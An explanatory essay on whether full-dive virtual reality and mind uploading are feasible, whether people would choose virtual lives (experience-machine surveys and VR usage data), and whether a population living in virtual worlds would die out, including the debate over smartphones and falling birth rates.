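Human implants also don't improve along a smooth curve. Neuralink used 1,024 electrodes in January 2024, and Expansión still gave that number in November 2026. At the start of 2026, Musk said a version with three times the capability could be ready late that year, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s Blindsight implant could help fully blind patients see*. Progress could jump decades ahead of the trend after one successful new design, or stop after one bad safety result.

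Surgery time is another constraint. Neuralink's threads carry 16 electrodes each, so a million electrodes would need 62,500 threads. Storyboard18 reports that the company's older robot took about 17 seconds to insert a thread and that a new one should take 1.5 seconds. Even at the new speed, inserting all the threads would take 26 hours of continuous work per patient. A million-channel device would therefore probably look more like the surface chip, with many electrodes on one piece of material.

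A million neurons may also be the wrong target. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used the 7.4-year trend to predict that no one would be able to record whole mammalian circuits for more than a century. But it also found that a much smaller number of patterns often accounts for most of the activity in the recorded neurons, so an implant might not need to record them all. The activity may look this simple partly because researchers give their animals simple tasks. All of these figures are about reading from the brain, so even if the trend continued exactly, we could infer very little from it about when anyone could write a convincing world into the brain.

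### Scan, translate, simulate

Uploading doesn't require a permanent link to a living brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, published a three-stage roadmap for it: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model of its neurons and connections, and running the model with a real or simulated body.

The most thorough recent assessment, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original brain. For example, you could train a language model on someone's diary until it wrote just like her. If you asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

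The scanning methods that show every connection destroy the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

In October 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A fly can walk, groom itself, find food and learn, so this was a large step up from the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and was for decades the only adult animal with a complete map. Researchers have since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly.

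The mouse brain is much larger, and the 2025 map covers only about 0.2% of it. The mapped piece, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, but people have corrected the tracing for only a small fraction of those neurons. The sample is unusually valuable because researchers had also recorded its activity while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare what the neurons did with how they were connected. Zanichelli and colleagues say such data is exceptionally rare.

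### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

Researchers have also imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed during an operation. The dataset takes up about 1.4 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same level of detail it would need:

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes

Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Storing that much would be very expensive, but recent compression methods have shrunk such images by up to 128 times. That would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13,000 petabytes, which a large technology company could store.

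Accurate tracing is a bigger problem. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Costs have fallen a long way, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the zebrafish price:

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall by a further factor of 8,600, to just over one cent. It fell by a factor of 165 in about 40 years, and at that rate it would take about 70 more years to fall far enough. It could take longer, because human neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a fish larva, or much less time if AI removes most of the checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software has already cut important kinds of error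 by a factor of ten or more.

Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than most people assume. The same assessment estimates that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the chips in its comparison. AI companies already run data centres with far more chips than that. A realistic human model might need much more memory per neuron, and moving data between chips would slow it down. But researchers have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. Those networks came no closer to reproducing a particular person, because nobody had the data to fill in the connections.

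### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a model of a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and that the virtual body could perform several behaviours. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation. Millions of people saw the claim.

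Eon Systems also wants to upload humans. Its *Announcement* (2026) says that a successful human upload "should feel like you" and would be free from illness and death. Two days later, the company published a more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which calls the fly a work in progress and a first step, and credits the earlier connectome and brain models the project relied on.

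Eon showed that a model based on a real fly's wiring could respond to a virtual environment and influence a virtual body, but this falls well short of an upload. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had combined existing models of the brain and body, and that the system seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements. It also raises the question of whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the brain activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

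A convincing video can't show that the brain model is right, because a virtual fly can look lifelike even if most of the model is wrong. If the virtual body already has software for walking, the brain model only has to supply a direction and a speed. In *The digital sphinx*, another team demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly body. According to a review that *eLife* published with the paper, the combination imitated a fly's behaviour satisfactorily after training, although it made no biological sense. A better test would be to switch off the same neurons in a real fly and in the model, and check whether both change in the same way.

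Eon's model is close, by neuron count, to the 90% threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain". Their definition of an emulation is much harder to meet, because it requires the model's neurons to work together as a fly's do. In 2025 they found no model of any animal that scored highly on all their measures, and the evidence from Eon doesn't change that.

### What a wiring map leaves out

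The roundworm C. elegans is the best argument for sceptics of mind uploading. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, and models can now reproduce some of its basic behaviour, but nobody has built a full, validated emulation. If a map of the connections were enough, someone should have built one by now.

An electron microscope shows where neurons meet, but it mostly can't show which receptors a neuron has, how easily it fires or which chemicals surround it. These details can change what a circuit does. In crabs, a circuit of about 30 neurons controls the rhythm of the stomach, and different signalling chemicals can make it produce different rhythms without changing the wiring. An accurate map of the wiring therefore wouldn't show which rhythm the circuit was producing.

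Recording the living brain could fill some of the gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to catch each signal. Researchers have recorded about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, but at lower speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical limits will prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future.

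One proposal is to measure everything possible in worms, fish and flies, learn rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and proteins, and apply those rules to a human connectome. Expansion microscopy could help, because it swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail, and it can label proteins at the same time. The plan is sensible if human neurons follow similar rules, but a rule that works in a fly may miss something that matters in a human.

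Nobody knows how much detail a human upload would need either. It might not need every molecule, just as you don't need to model every atom in a bridge to predict how it will bend. A rough copy might walk and talk but lack the memories that would make it a copy of a particular person. Even if the copy were perfect, we still wouldn't know whether it was conscious or whether it was the same person as the original.

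### Could AI shorten the work?

Supporters of both technologies reasonably object that the long timelines extrapolated above assume people will keep doing the research at roughly the old pace. If AI systems become as capable as many of their developers expect, they could design electrodes, decode signals and trace neurons much faster.

AI has already done some of this in connectomics, where better software is one of the main reasons costs have fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the equivalent of 50,000 extra researchers could make a big difference.

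But researchers would still have to wait for results from living people. Participants in Neuralink's new trial should expect to commit about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), and the FDA may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application. Suppose that full dive requires five more generations of implant, each with three years of design followed by four years of trials and review:

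5 × (3 + 4) = 35 years

If AI made the design stage 30 times as fast, each generation would still take 4.1 years, so all five would take 20.5 years, and the whole programme would be only 1.7 times as fast. Companies could shorten this by overlapping the generations, and governments could do so by relaxing the rules. AI might also find a method that needs fewer generations, or no surgery. But scarring from a brain implant, like some of a drug's side effects, can take years to appear. Finding out early whether an implant scars the brain over ten years would require a model of the brain good enough to replace the trial, and building that model would take many experiments.

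The rules are likely to be stricter for entertainment implants than for medical ones. Neuralink's new trial is for people severely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who have a strong reason to accept brain surgery. Healthy gamers have less reason to, because they can use a headset. If surgery caused serious complications in 1% of people, giving implants to 100 million healthy people would seriously harm a million of them.

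Uploading avoids that problem if technicians scan only people who have already died, but it needs a huge amount of equipment. Suppose a future microscope could image a cubic millimetre in a month and AI did all the tracing instantly. One microscope would take 1.2 million months, or 100,000 years, to image a human brain, and 10,000 microscopes would take ten years. Robots could build more microscopes, and a new kind of scanner might be thousands of times faster, but someone would first have to invent, build and test it.

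These obstacles don't rule out either technology, and "not in our lifetimes" is a riskier forecast than it was before AI started doing research. But they do mean that a superintelligence arriving in 2030 wouldn't necessarily bring full dive or uploading in 2031. The worm may give the earliest sign of how much AI can help with uploading, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers can run thousands of experiments on it without hospital approval. If AI systems can't build a simulated worm that reacts correctly when someone switches off neurons it was never trained on, they are a long way from uploading a person.

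## Would most people choose to live in a virtual world?

Full-dive virtual reality would change very little if nobody wanted to live in it. On the forums, guesses at the share of people who would stay in the physical world range from 1% to 99%. Since about 2010, philosophers have collected data by asking people whether they would choose a similar life. We can also look at how much people use the simpler virtual worlds that companies already sell.

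### The offer Nozick expected people to refuse

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines you floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain to make you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay outside to look after them. Nozick tells readers to ignore who would service the machines if everybody used one.

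Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into his experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought somebody who had floated in a tank for years would not be brave or cowardly, kind or cruel. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine would confine them to a world no deeper than what people can make.

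In 1989 Nozick added that few parents would wish their child a happy life in which critics secretly laughed at his art, his wife was unfaithful and his children detested him, even if he never found out. He concluded that people want some things to be true, not only to feel true.

He was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. He was asking what is valuable, not predicting how many people would buy a machine. Most of the later experiments had the same purpose, so they give only indirect evidence about what people would do.

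### What people say when someone asks them

Most people's first reaction is to refuse the experience machine, as Nozick expected. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons the thought experiment rules out, such as worry that the machine might malfunction. Without those students, about 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still chose reality.

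But people may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias". *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10% accepted, although you would expect roughly half to have received the one they liked less. Losing something tends to matter to people about twice as much as gaining something equally good.

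One way to check for this bias is to reverse the starting point. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told American students that their whole life so far had taken place inside an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He used three versions of the story, with 24 students for each. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

| What students heard about their real life | Share who would leave the machine |
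|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared above all about reality, most would have chosen to leave in every version. De Brigard concludes that Nozick's thought experiment is no evidence that people value contact with reality. But the samples are very small. With 24 students, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the Monaco and no-information results are indistinguishable. Only the prison result clearly differs from the others.

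The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard had overlooked relationships. A student who left the machine for Monaco would lose everyone she had thought of as her parents and friends. Wanting to keep them is a strong reason to refuse to move, not an irrational bias.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of students said that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16% who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) divides the increase into three parts. Removing distractions from the story added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting his past evenly between the machine and reality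 added another 12. On those figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the increase.

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found evidence against the idea that philosophers are better than students at setting such distractions aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

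Boris's machine life was also much more enjoyable than his real one. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people the same question. This time 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

People seem to value reality, but many would give it up for a large enough gain in happiness. Their answers also depend on how strange the offer sounds. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) found that 29% of participants would plug into a machine, while 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. People might be even more willing to use a headset they could take off whenever they liked.

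### What if your friends have already gone?

In slides from 2018, Weijers reports two surveys that test Smith's point about relationships. He asked Americans with at least a high-school education to imagine that in 2062 someone offers them a permanent place in an experience machine. Their life there would be far more enjoyable and just as long. They wouldn't meet any real people, but they would experience enhanced versions of their favourite ones. They wouldn't know they were in a machine.

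Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept. Weijers then told a second group of 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines. Whatever the participants chose, they would never have contact with their real family and friends again. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

You can turn these two figures into a rough model of adoption. Suppose that willingness rises in a straight line, from 42% when nobody is inside to 68% when everyone else is. The first 42% go in, which makes more people willing, so the share inside rises to 53%, then 56%, and so on. It settles where the share inside equals the share willing to be there:

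share inside = 0.42 + 0.26 × share inside

share inside = 0.42 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 57%

A majority would then live in the virtual world, but 43% of people would still be outside it. About a third would refuse to move even if everyone else had, so in this model some people always stay in the physical world.

The straight line is only a guess. Weijers's second group had lost *all* their family and friends, and losing half of them might have much less than half the effect. The answer also depends on how many people would accept while nobody else was inside:

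| Assumption | Share inside |
|---|---|
| Willingness rises in a straight line from 42% | 57% |
| It rises only for people whose two closest companions have both gone | 48% |
| It rises only for people whose five closest companions have all gone | 42% |
| It rises in a straight line, but from the 16% who accepted Nozick's version | 22% |

The second and third rows assume that each companion decides independently. Families would probably decide together, which would push both figures up. But sampling error alone could move each survey result by eight or nine points, enough to put even the 57% figure below half. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a majority rather than a large minority.

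It also assumes that people get the offer once. If the 43% outside got it again every year, and 2% of those remaining accepted each time, only about 16% of the population would still be outside after 50 years, provided nobody left the machine. If people could leave, the result would depend on how many came back, which we can't learn from an experiment about a permanent choice.

### How far can you trust these answers?

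Weijers told people to ignore how their choice would affect family, friends, dependants and society, and asked what would be best for themselves. A father might answer that the machine would be better for him, but still refuse to leave his six-year-old to use it. So the surveys probably overestimate how many people would enter the machine while others still depended on them.

The surveys could also underestimate demand. Weijers's machine is permanent and solitary, while a commercial virtual world would probably offer a trial and let you meet your real friends there. In his second survey, joining the machine didn't reunite people with their families, and more of them might have accepted if it had.

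Smith thought no survey could settle the matter, because people filling in a form can't put themselves in the position of making such an enormous decision. That seems too pessimistic about the large differences, such as the one between the prison and Monaco, but it is a good reason not to treat 42% as a forecast. The two groups were also separate samples recruited online, and Weijers presented the results at a conference as work in progress.

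Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's answers. In the first survey, people who were more interested in virtual reality, had felt more depressed that week, or scored higher on closed-mindedness were more likely to accept. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in virtual reality was linked to about 37% lower odds of refusing. For example, if someone had a 50% chance of refusing, a similar person who scored one point higher would have about a 39% chance. Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be coincidences. In the second survey, neither interest in virtual reality nor depression made a clear difference.

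### What people do with today's virtual worlds

So far, very few people have tried to spend their lives in virtual reality. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, when its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to work and socialise in an immersive "metaverse". A year later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal documents, that Horizon Worlds, the company's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Hasselberger (2024), in *All Aboard for Virtual Utopia?*, mentions a metaverse party that cost the European Union nearly €400,000 and reportedly attracted five guests.

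Sales of headsets have been weak too. Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, estimated that shipments of virtual-reality headsets fell by 12% in 2024, the third annual fall in a row. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $19 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's jobs, closed several game studios and moved money towards the glasses. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica said it had sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Most of those glasses take photos, play sound and answer questions while the wearer walks around in the physical world, and don't show a virtual one.

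Many people who own a headset rarely use it. In a spring 2023 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29% of American teenagers had a virtual-reality device, but only 4% used one every day. Price can't explain why people don't use headsets they already own.

Virtual worlds on ordinary screens are far more popular. Roblox, a platform where users build and play one another's games, reported 151.5 million daily users and 39.6 billion hours of use in the third quarter of 2025. For an average day, that is:

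39.6 billion ÷ (151.5 million × 92 days) ≈ 2.8 hours per user

Television takes up a similar amount of time. Americans aged 15 and over watched an average of 2.6 hours a day in 2024, according to the government's time-use survey. People already spend much of their free time on invented worlds, but they can still notice what is happening around them and do other things, such as eat dinner, at the same time.

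AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are another partial substitute for physical life. Replika, one of the best-known, has more than ten million users, according to Hasselberger. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers. Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. Among the users, 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 6% did the opposite. For most of these teenagers, the companions were an addition to their social lives.

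### Poor headsets, or a lasting preference?

The optimistic explanation for weak demand is that the equipment isn't good enough. Headsets are heavy, make some people sick and offer almost nothing to touch, smell or taste. If so, demand should grow as the equipment improves, though the technical obstacles to full dive could delay a full test of this explanation for decades.

The other explanation is that most people don't want to be cut off from their surroundings for long. A parent can play a phone game while watching a toddler, but can't safely do so in a headset. Better graphics wouldn't help, and full dive would make the problem worse, because the parent couldn't see or hear the toddler at all.

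The poor sales of Apple's Vision Pro are weak evidence that most people wouldn't choose to live in a virtual world. When it went on sale in 2024, it had a much sharper picture than earlier headsets, but it also cost $3,499 and weighed more than half a kilogram, so its failure doesn't show that people would reject a cheap, comfortable version. A better test would be to give a large group of people excellent, lightweight headsets and see how many hours a day they used them after a year, when the novelty had worn off. The popularity of Roblox, which most people play without a headset, already suggests that demand for virtual worlds is large and that people mainly dislike the headset.

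Preferences can also change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that as virtual reality becomes more familiar, the experience machine may seem less frightening and most people might eventually accept it. Someone who grew up playing with friends in Roblox may find it easier to imagine moving into a virtual world than Nozick's first readers did in 1974.

### What AI and the end of paid work might change

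Today a studio may need hundreds of people and several years to build one large virtual world. If AI could generate a convincing world on request, each user could have one tailored to them, with characters who remembered every conversation and never got bored. There would no longer be a shortage of things to do in virtual reality.

People may not want private virtual worlds. Weijers's results suggest that many people would stay in reality because of their relationships, and a private world contains no real friends. AI companions would have to replace those friends, or people would have to share worlds. A shared world can't fit everyone's wishes perfectly, because some of those wishes will conflict.

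The end of paid work would give people more free time, so they could spend more hours in virtual worlds even if their tastes didn't change. Suppose somebody is awake for 112 hours a week, works for 40 and spends half of the remaining 72 in virtual worlds. That is 36 hours, or 32% of her waking life. If AI takes over her job and she still spends half her free time in virtual worlds, the total rises to 56 hours, or half of her waking life.

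Her share might rise further. The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst found that for American men aged 21 to 30, gaming and other recreational computing is a "leisure luxury", meaning that time spent on it grows faster than total free time. They estimated that improvements in these activities since 2004 had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3%. The effect is small, but these men gave up wages to play, which people whose jobs had disappeared would not have to do.

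The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Hasselberger quotes, speculates that people whom AI has made economically unnecessary might spend more and more time in virtual worlds that are more exciting than the "drab reality outside". How drab reality became would depend on who received the money AI generated. De Brigard's students overwhelmingly preferred the machine to prison, and people left poor and without influence by automation might make a similar choice. If the gains were widely shared, physical life would improve too, and virtual worlds would have to compete with travel, sport and whole afternoons spent with one's children.

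### Would it be a loss?

Nozick would have regarded a mass move into experience machines as a disaster, even if everyone inside was happy. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, disagrees about virtual worlds. He argues in a Taipei Times interview that "virtual reality is genuine reality". In his view, conversations in a virtual world are real, and so are virtual objects, although they consist of bits instead of quarks and electrons. He expects that people will eventually be able to spend most of their lives in such worlds and that those lives can be good.

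In the mature virtual reality Chalmers has in mind, you could meet other people through their avatars and make your own decisions. If you wrote a novel there, you would really have written it, and your friends could really read it. He isn't defending Nozick's machine, where users don't know where they are, their experiences are programmed in advance, and the friends they make don't exist.

That is a good answer to Nozick's first reason, because people would be doing things and not only seeming to. It also answers much of the second. Someone who spends an evening comforting a friend in a virtual café has still been kind. Courage is harder to show, since climbing a virtual Everest involves no risk of falling to your death. But people can also show courage by admitting a mistake or ending a bad marriage, and they could do both in a virtual world.

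Nozick's third reason still applies, because a virtual world is made by people. In 1989 he considered a machine that gave everyone the same illusion, and thought it would be less objectionable but still objectionable. He wanted a reality that was both shared and actual. Chalmers would deny that a virtual world is an illusion if everyone in it knows it is virtual. He accepts that some people may prefer physical reality, but he calls this an "optional preference" and doesn't think it irrational to prefer an artificial environment.

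Hasselberger thinks this treats something essential as a matter of taste. In his view, human beings are living bodies, and activities such as swimming in the sea or holding a newborn child get their meaning from that fact. Designers create every detail of a virtual sea for someone to enjoy, whereas the real sea exists without regard to us, which is part of why people find it awe-inspiring. He accepts that a machine might one day reproduce the sensations perfectly, but says the experience would not have the same significance.

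His argument is a good reason to think a world without wild nature would be missing something, but it is less convincing as a reason to think nobody could live a good life there. Many people in large cities rarely see the sea or a dark sky, and we don't usually think their lives have failed. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online world that opened in 2003, where users already find meaning and fulfilment.

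Hasselberger's argument about companions is stronger. He argues that someone who loves a chatbot is in a one-sided relationship, because the chatbot can't love her back. If he is right, a private world full of AI characters would be much closer to Nozick's machine than to Chalmers's shared world, and the deceived artist in Nozick's example would be a fair comparison. The main difference is that a person in the private world would know, at least at first, that her friends were artificial. Companies might find private worlds easier to sell than shared ones, because they could design every character to please the customer.

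Chalmers himself notes that people in virtual worlds would still need real food and exercise, and he worries that they might neglect problems such as climate change. He also worries that a corporation that owned a virtual world could control everything in its residents' surroundings. It could, for example, change what their friends look like or remove the street they live on. Chalmers doesn't recommend abandoning physical reality in the near future, and he doubts that everyone ever would.

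His case is strongest for people who choose a virtual life freely and can leave it, and weaker for someone who enters because she has lost her job and home, or who can't leave because her body has wasted away. She might be happier inside, as De Brigard's prisoners would be, but that is little reason to approve of the world that left her with that choice.

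## Would a population living in virtual worlds die out?

People who moved into virtual worlds would still grow old and die, so their population would last only if they had enough children. The forum posters who expect virtual reality to end humanity usually don't explain why people would have too few. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, tried to explain it in a short essay about why we have never met any aliens.

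### Why pleasure might replace children

Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, starts from the same point about evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares make. People follow cues that used to go with having descendants, such as tasty food and attractive partners, rather than aiming for descendants directly.

Technology can supply these cues more easily than the real thing can. Soda costs less than fresh fruit juice, and watching the sitcom *Friends* takes much less effort than maintaining friendships. Miller thinks this kind of technology improves faster than people can evolve resistance to it, so they gradually spend more time on their pleasures and less on their children, even if nobody decides against having a family. He suspects that most intelligent species die out slowly in this way.

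Contraception shows that people can separate a pleasure from its evolutionary purpose and have fewer children as a result. But Miller offers little evidence that entertainment has the same effect. He says, without giving figures, that people read more novels and had fewer children after the invention of printing. He also argues that most inventions now concern virtual entertainment. His evidence is that companies such as IBM and Hitachi receive the most patents, but hospitals and factories also use those companies' products.

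Many people also want children for their own sake, a desire that television doesn't satisfy. Full-dive virtual reality might come closer by simulating a convincing baby that slept through the night and never got seriously ill. If most people found that as satisfying as raising a real child, Miller's argument would be much stronger than it is for today's entertainment.

Miller expects some people to resist, and he predicts that these "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth". People differ in self-control and conscientiousness, and some of that variation is heritable. Those who resist will have more children and pass on both their temperament and their values. He thinks this is already happening among religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism.

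### What if only 1% of people resist?

Suppose that 99% of today's eight billion people move into virtual worlds and have so few children that each generation is half the size of the last. The other 1% stay outside, and each of their generations is 50% larger than the one before. If nobody changes sides, the population in millions is:

| Generation | Virtual population | Resisters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
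| 0 | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 3,960 | 120 | 4,080 |
| 2 | 1,980 | 180 | 2,160 |
| 3 | 990 | 270 | 1,260 |
| 4 | 495 | 405 | 900 |
| 5 | 247.5 | 607.5 | 855 |
| 6 | 124 | 911 | 1,035 |
| 12 | 2 | 10,380 | 10,382 |

The total population falls by almost 90% and then recovers. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population reaches its lowest point after about 150 years and passes eight billion again within 360. Starting with fewer resisters would delay the recovery but not prevent it. If only 800,000 people stayed outside, they would need about 23 generations to reach eight billion.

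The result changes if the resisters' children can leave. Their numbers then change each generation by a factor of:

1.5 × share of children who stay

If 80% stay, the factor is 1.2 and the resisters' population still grows, though it would take about 25 generations to reach eight billion. If two thirds stay, the factor is 1 and their population stays the same size. If fewer than two thirds stay, their population shrinks too, and nobody replaces the people dying out in the virtual worlds.

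Even then, extinction would take a long time. If 60% of the children stayed out of the virtual worlds, the resisters would shrink by 10% a generation, and 80 million people would take more than 170 generations, or about 5,000 years, to disappear. The share who stayed out would probably rise over that time, because the most easily tempted families would leave first. Some people might also return. The whole species would die out only if the virtual worlds kept drawing in the descendants of the people who had resisted longest.

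### Are those growth rates realistic?

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at about 1.05 each generation would be half the size of the last. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) gives the median for the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD as 1.44 in 2023, down from 1.71 in 2007. South Korea, at 0.72, was already far below the model's assumption. Growth of 50% a generation needs about 3.15 children per woman. Israel, where people also own smartphones, comes fairly close at 2.85.

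The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology, grow faster than the resisters in the model. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which tracks their numbers, says that their families have five or more children on average and that at least 85% of those children join the church as adults. Taking the lower figures:

(5 ÷ 2.1) × 0.85 ≈ 2.0

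The Amish population should therefore roughly double each generation. It grew slightly faster than that, from about 178,000 in 2000 to 411,000 in 2025. With five children per family, the population could lose 58% of its children without shrinking.

The Amish retention rate of 85% is good evidence that a community can live beside a rich, entertaining society for generations and keep most of its children. It is weaker evidence about full dive, since young Amish people have been turning down cars and television rather than a world designed around their wishes. The risk of losing their closest relationships also helps to keep them in the community. The Amish rely on other Americans as customers and doctors, and those people would be moving into virtual worlds.

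High fertility can also collapse within a generation. Women in Catholic Quebec had nearly four children each in 1960 but fewer than 1.4 in 1987, after rapid changes in religion, education and family life. So for the resisters to prevent extinction, their descendants would have to keep rejecting virtual worlds and keep wanting large families.

### Do smartphones lower birth rates?

The first years of the iPhone provide the closest thing to a test of Miller's argument. Births per 1,000 American women aged 15–44 have fallen by 22% since 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale. The birth rate didn't recover when the economy did, although economists had first blamed the recession for the decline.

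Until February 2011, Americans could normally use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) used this restriction to compare 914 counties where the network reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10%. Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26% in the high-coverage counties and by 13.8% in the low-coverage ones.

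The covered counties were much more urban, so part of that gap could have other causes. Myers and Hooper adjusted for this in two ways. One gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in race, urban population and voting, and the other to those whose births had followed a similar path before 2007. They estimated that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8% among women aged 15–19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20–24. Scaled up, this would explain 33–52% of the national decline between 2007 and 2011. In CBS News' *America's birth rate has plunged. Are smartphones to blame?*, Myers said this leaves "about half to two-thirds unexplained".

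In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Dowd (2026) is not persuaded that it did. AT&T built its network where customers were richer and lived closer together, and the housing crash may have hit those places differently. The demographic adjustment also relied heavily on a few unusual counties, which left an effective sample of only 77 counties. Dowd would be more convinced if AT&T coverage predicted births but not home foreclosures.

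The size of the effect is hard to believe as well. In 2011 only about one in eight Americans aged 20–24 owned an iPhone. Myers and Hooper calculate that if people paired up at random in the covered counties, at least one partner would have had an iPhone in 27% of couples. Their larger estimate for 2011 is a 10.1% fall in births at that age, so births among those couples would have to fall by:

10.1% ÷ 27% ≈ 37%

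Their smaller estimate implies 14%. They point out that phones could also affect people who didn't own one, for example if their friends stopped holding parties. But Instagram appeared only in October 2010, and the App Store didn't exist when most of the babies born in 2008 were conceived.

Myers and Hooper also ran the comparison for Verizon and Sprint, which had good networks but no iPhone. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence yet for the claim, because births in those carriers' areas began to fall only when the carriers got smartphones. But in the same charts, Dowd finds a significant effect for Sprint at ages 20–24 before it had any smartphones, and one for Verizon among women aged 25–39. Neither effect should appear if the iPhone was the cause.

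Evidence from other countries makes the recession a less likely explanation for the fall in teenage births. In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) found a similar break in the trend in 19 rich countries, although the recession affected them very differently and Australia avoided it. In England and Wales, the rate of conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and by 8.9% a year afterwards. Rough terrain makes networks harder to build, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also compared counties by terrain. They found larger falls in births where coverage was better, though this comparison could mislead if hilly counties were changing in other ways. They think smartphones sped up a decline that had already begun.

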